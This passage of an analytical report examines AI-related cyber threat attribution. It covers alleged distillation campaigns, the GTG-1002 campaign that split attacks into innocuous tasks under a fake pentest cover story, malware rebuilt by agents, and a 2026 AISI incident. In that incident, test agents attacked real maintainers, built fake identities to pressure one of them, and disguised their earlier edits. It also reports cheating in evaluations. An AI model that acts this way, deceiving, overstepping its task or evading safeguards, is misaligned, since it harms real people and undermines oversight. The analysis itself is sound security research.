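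Anthropic linked the accounts by comparing IP addresses, timing, payment methods and the technical data attached to requests. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Technical data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services.

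The accusations then grew with Anthropic's September report, which names seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them. The last column shows each count divided by the length of the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
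| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have sent its February total in about four hours. Anthropic may also have become better at recognising this traffic, so the growth in the counts probably overstates the growth in copying. The counts also mix different activities. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Both companies saved exchanges for training, but Anthropic describes the amount only for Moonshot, which it says kept "at least a portion".

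Alibaba behaved like a persistent adversary. When Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several developers used the same resellers. An analyst who grouped accounts by reseller alone would have mistaken three companies for one. Networks of hijacked routers cause the same problem in ordinary intrusions.

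### How well the accusations stand up

The three developers named in February had not replied to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, and TechInformed reported that none had responded publicly. Their silence is weak evidence, since a company may have legal or political reasons not to answer.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these developers and supports American limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the copying strengthens the case for those limits. The evidence for large-scale extraction is strong, since it's hard to think of an innocent reason for thousands of fraudulent accounts to send such similar requests. The evidence for which company was behind each campaign is good but mostly private. Anthropic has not published the payment records or technical data, so outsiders cannot check its attributions.

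It is much less clear how much the developers gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the improvement was "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not measure it precisely.

In September the American government made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies' support makes the accusations somewhat more credible, but Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed hard for the investigation, so it may rely partly on the two companies' evidence.

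The advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek may well have copied other models on the list.

Other American companies worry that the campaign against copying will go too far. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised access to data. The letter defends distillation but not the use of fake accounts. Caixin Global also quotes a Chinese specialist who says that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Fortune (2026) discussed the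 accusations alongside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle copyright claims over its own training data. The settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to champion intellectual property, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

### Innocent users and privacy

The American agencies suggest several signs of a distillation campaign, including accounts that run continuously and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A small software company that leaves an agent working overnight could also show both signs.

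Even a good detector would flag many honest accounts. Suppose 25,000 of a service's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector flags 90 percent of these and 0.5 percent of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and about 49,900 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest. Linking accounts can reduce these errors, because an honest company seldom shares payment cards and request templates with hundreds of strangers. But if the link is wrong, the service may punish the whole group.

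Anthropic can require a flagged user to prove their identity, which is a nuisance for an honest customer but lets them clear themselves. The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. These measures belong under "degrade" and "deceive" in the kill chain's course-of-action matrix. They make copying less profitable without making it clear to the copier that they need a new account. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing there was anything to appeal. Secret measures should therefore require much stronger evidence than an identity check does.

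Tracking also requires the company to keep and read records. Some customers use Claude with zero data retention, which leaves no copy of their requests. This protects a law firm's clients, for example, but the covert virology platform used it to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic argues that safe access to the most advanced biology capabilities will require some data retention and checks on users' institutions.

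Anthropic's September report also shows how much an AI company can see. One person whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had put internal code and working passwords into what appeared to be Moonshot's own model. Anthropic's investigators could then read them, although the engineer had no way of knowing that Claude was involved. Identity checks also shut out people who can't or won't show documents, including some who have good reason to fear their government.

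### Attackers who move elsewhere

A ban may only send the attacker to another company. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The virology platform automatically sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different points in one operation.

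No single company can see all of such a campaign, so companies share information. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. In the dating-app case, it notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and sent Apple and Google details they could use against the apps. It also published domain names, app identifiers and an IP address. The address dated from April and the report from September, so the address may have been out of date when the report came out. The app identifiers were probably more useful, since the studio had to give its apps names that the app stores could recognise.

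The American agencies want model developers, cloud companies and services that resell access to compare their records, and a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires government agencies to form partnerships with AI companies against distillation. A common vocabulary would help. The September advisory uses MITRE's ATLAS catalogue to describe the campaigns, but according to Help Net Security, ATLAS does not cover some of the methods, including the grey market in resold access. Lawfare expects that market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban, because there is so much money in it, and considers direct action against particular companies a more promising deterrent.

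None of these measures works on a model that the attacker has downloaded, because it runs on the attacker's own computer and its developer has no account to ban and no record to search. Llama could have run this way in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, and then the only work in any company's logs would have been the harmless half done by Claude. OpenAI reports that the Chinese strategy for what its planners call "cyber special operations" already emphasises Chinese models that operators run themselves.

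## What changes when AI carries out the intrusion

Campaign tracking relies on attackers reusing tools and servers, which they do partly because new ones cost money. AI that writes malware and sets up servers could make replacements almost free. It could also finish a theft before analysts have compared the attack with earlier ones. How well campaign tracking continues to work depends on which parts of an attack AI makes cheaper and which stay the same.

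### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its AI programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

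The group had built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and supplied the cover story |
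| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once and looked for weak points | Very little |
| 3. Finding flaws | Found flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| 4. Spreading | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
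| 6. Keeping records | Wrote notes on every phase | Probably passed the access to other teams |

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, with five to twenty minutes of review. Even if the reviews took the longest time and Claude's work took the shortest, one person could have supervised six such tasks at once.

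Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests but did not explain the calculation. The estimate presumably leaves out work that Anthropic could not see, such as building the attack software. People had more influence than their share of the work suggests, because they chose the victims and decided what to steal.

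Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group mostly used open-source security tools, so victims had little custom malware to recognise. A victim that found a common network scanner in its records would learn almost nothing about who had used it.

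Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's account. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), a collection of comments from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that the company did not say how it detected the operation or traced it to China. Anthropic's report also contains no addresses, domain names or file hashes that others could look for in their own logs. Jason Van der Schyff, a fellow at the institute, attributes the attackers' success to their skill at getting around safeguards rather than to an unusually powerful model.

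The evidence that software carried out most of the intrusion is fairly good, because requests came several times a second, faster than any person could type. The attribution to China depends on trusting Anthropic. The company has some commercial interest in the story, since it sells AI and recommends it for defence, but it also had to admit that its own product had helped spies.

### Which steps AI makes cheaper

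Automating 90 percent of the tasks in an attack need not make the attack 90 percent cheaper, because the remaining tasks may be the expensive ones. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a method that they compare to measuring inflation. They choose a "basket" of typical attacks, estimate what each step costs, and test how much an AI model reduces that cost.

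To find which steps take the most resources, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks, including the Target breach. The experts estimated the resources a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each attack without AI. The researchers call a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of the total.

| Step | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
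|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

(The paper doesn't define the counts in the last column, but this reading fits the averages.)

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, divided in these proportions. If AI made installation free, the attacker would save only about $3,200, compared with about $32,000 if AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90 percent. After that cut, reconnaissance would be the most expensive step, at 28 percent of the new total, and making weaponization free would save less than $4,000 more.

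A shortage of people can be a bottleneck too. If a ransomware gang can negotiate with only three victims a week, it gains little from AI that writes 10,000 emails a day instead of 1,000.

These shares are rough. Only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and the 13 cases were unusually damaging. One of them, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, distorts the dollar figures. Including it raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000.

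Rodriguez and colleagues also gave 50 hacking challenges to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. It succeeded at 40 percent of the tasks on avoiding detection or attribution, but only about 6 percent of those on exploiting flaws. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. Newer models score higher, especially at writing exploits, but this way of testing them still works.

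### Testing a whole attack

A model that can do each step of an intrusion may still fail to link them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for hacking-related misuse. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated the AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills.

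In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models reliably, but they are enough to show that AI can carry out a long attack without help.

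The networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them. If defenders had an independent 5 percent chance of catching the agent at each of the 32 steps, it would escape detection only 19 percent of the time (0.95³²), and a 60 percent success rate would fall to about 12 percent. A real company could catch the agent more or less often, but success against an unguarded network does not show that an agent can avoid detection. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to check how a model reached its goal.

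Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits for known flaws. That work probably falls mostly under weaponization, the most expensive step in Google's survey, so progress on it could matter a lot to attackers.

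The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI explains that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on searching.

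Stronger models have come out since. On another test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview finished 29 percent of its runs, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, finished 37 percent.

### Malware that agents rebuild

A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, which tampered with hotel Wi-Fi, used AI to help its malware avoid detection. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and, if any did, altered and rebuilt it until none did. Other automated workflows registered domains, set up servers and sent phishing emails. The human operator stepped in mostly to adjust the workflows' instructions.

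This weakens the economic argument for reuse. In the earlier example of a $100,000 theft, replacing a backdoor for $20,000 is worthwhile only if reusing the old one raises the risk of failure by more than 20 percentage points. If a new backdoor costs $200, that threshold falls to 0.2 points, so the attacker should replace the backdoor at almost any sign of detection. Tools, which Bianco placed near the top of his Pyramid of Pain, become almost as easy to change as hashes.

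The speed of rebuilding malware matters as well as the cost. Suppose each new version works for 10 days before security products detect it, and the attacker then needs 20 days to replace it. The attacker has working malware a third of the time. If agents can rebuild it in an hour, that share rises to more than 99 percent. Defenders could bring it down to half by detecting each version in an hour instead of 10 days.

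Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but says only that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It doesn't report how long each rebuild took or how long the new versions went undetected. The agents could respond only to detections they could see. An attacker can test malware against a commercial product, but usually not against rules that a company wrote itself and keeps private. This is a reason for companies to develop their own indicators from the attacks they receive.

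Exploits may also become easier to produce. At least two operators of GTG-10007, another group in Anthropic's September report, were undergraduates in the Chinese city of Changsha. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month. Two attacks that use the same unknown exploit are probably related, because few people have it. An attacker with a steady supply could use a different one for each victim, leaving no shared exploit to link the attacks.

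### What still connects the attacks

Attackers still reuse methods even though AI makes replacements easy to produce. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 found one successful way into an AI company, then tried it on about thirty such companies in roughly four days, with slight changes for each. If the attacks were evenly spaced, about one every three hours, a first victim that shared the method within a day could have warned roughly 22 of the others before they were attacked. A warning after a week would have been too late for all of them.

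Attackers are careless too. One person connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, exposed a server address and the access tokens for several Telegram bots.

An attacker's goals are harder to change than its files. GTG-20006 repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and military drone technology. It often got into email accounts by abusing a legitimate sign-in process, then registered its own devices with the victim's organisation. Switching to new malware would not hide those registrations. But several groups can share an interest in drones or use the same sign-in trick, so analysts still need more than one such link to connect an intrusion to a particular group.

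Stolen credentials can be a stronger link because they connect one intrusion directly to the next. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such a key lets software use a model, and the key's owner is billed for the use. In the Diamond Model, analysts could draw an arc from the theft of the key to each later attack. If they overlook the theft, they may blame the key's owner for the attacks.

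The company that runs a model may be able to see a whole campaign when each victim sees only its own part. Anthropic used this wider view to connect about 30 targets to GTG-1002. The company can't see what attackers do with a model they have downloaded and run themselves, and these attackers give up little capability. AISI found that recent downloadable models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

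AI also makes some familiar clues to an attacker's identity misleading. A single French-speaking activist, working for a month with stolen AI keys, got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. An operation of that size would once have suggested a team. Several groups also used public attack software such as PentAGI, which could make unrelated intrusions look alike. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

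Campaign tracking will therefore probably still help defenders prepare for the next attack, but it will help less in stopping the current one. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Analysts who need days to compare intrusions would have been too late. Automatic controls, such as limits on what one token can do, would have been more likely to stop the attackers.

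### Defenders' use of AI

The companies in Project Glasswing provide some of the best evidence that AI helps defenders. Palo Alto Networks says AI models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) in under three weeks, though this is the company's own estimate and it sells security products. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said it found no new kinds of flaw.

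The results were much weaker for curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. Other AI scanners had already examined curl, so there may have been little left to find. Companies with less carefully checked software would probably gain more.

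Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real problems. Unlike the study of Project Glasswing, this exercise looked for mistakes that a software maker's patch would not correct.

None of these results shows how many break-ins the work prevented. Google's bottleneck argument also applies to defence. If AI finds 300 flaws a month and a company can fix 50, finding 600 helps only if the company gets better at choosing which to fix. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of how severe each flaw is, which would save time in choosing what to fix.

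### When the model chooses the attack

People chose the targets in all of these campaigns. In July 2026, AI agents attacked people they had not been told to attack. AISI was comparing seven models on two cyber ranges at the time. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

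In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

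The task was hard, and AISI had sometimes misconfigured the instructions so that no permitted solution seemed to exist. But in some runs agents behaved this way even when the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

Most of a Diamond event for this attack is easy to fill in. The capability was malicious code and fake identities, the infrastructure included GitHub accounts and the anonymity network Tor, and the victims were the project and its maintainer. The adversary is harder to name. The agent did the work of the Diamond Model's "operator", but there was no obvious "customer", since AISI had not wanted the attack and gained nothing from it. Anthropic made the model but was not running it.

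The most useful record would name the agent and its model as the operator, list AISI separately as the organisation running it, and leave the customer blank. This would help the victim find the people who could stop the attack. Labelling AISI simply as the adversary would suggest that it was hostile and likely to return.

The agent's intent is also hard to determine. In its October follow-up, AISI edited the model's summary of its work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model separately, it could agree that an attack would be harmful and still carry it out. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which an agent judged it more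 likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test.

The model's explanations are therefore weak evidence of why it attacked, and its task is better evidence. The agent was trying to solve the range, and attacking the maintainer was one possible way to do it. If analysts use "intent" to mean the goal that best explains the agent's actions, they can predict that it will try another way when this one fails, without settling what the model believed or whether it can intend anything in the human sense.

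A victim's records may not show what the AI was told. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, then connected it to the real internet by mistake. The people affected would have had no way to see those instructions.

Researchers can return a model to the moment before a decision and see what it does next, which they can't do with a human spy. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic did this from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

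Unrelated organisations running the same model could produce similar attacks. Analysts might group these attacks by their shared methods and wrongly infer a single adversary. Grouping the attacks by model would still be useful, because the developer could change the model and reduce all of them at once.

Even shared accounts can mislead analysts. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the login details for its GitHub account, and agents in later runs found and used the accounts and files left behind. GitHub's analysts could have mistaken this for one group returning under the same identity. The runs had the same organiser, but nobody had planned them as a campaign.
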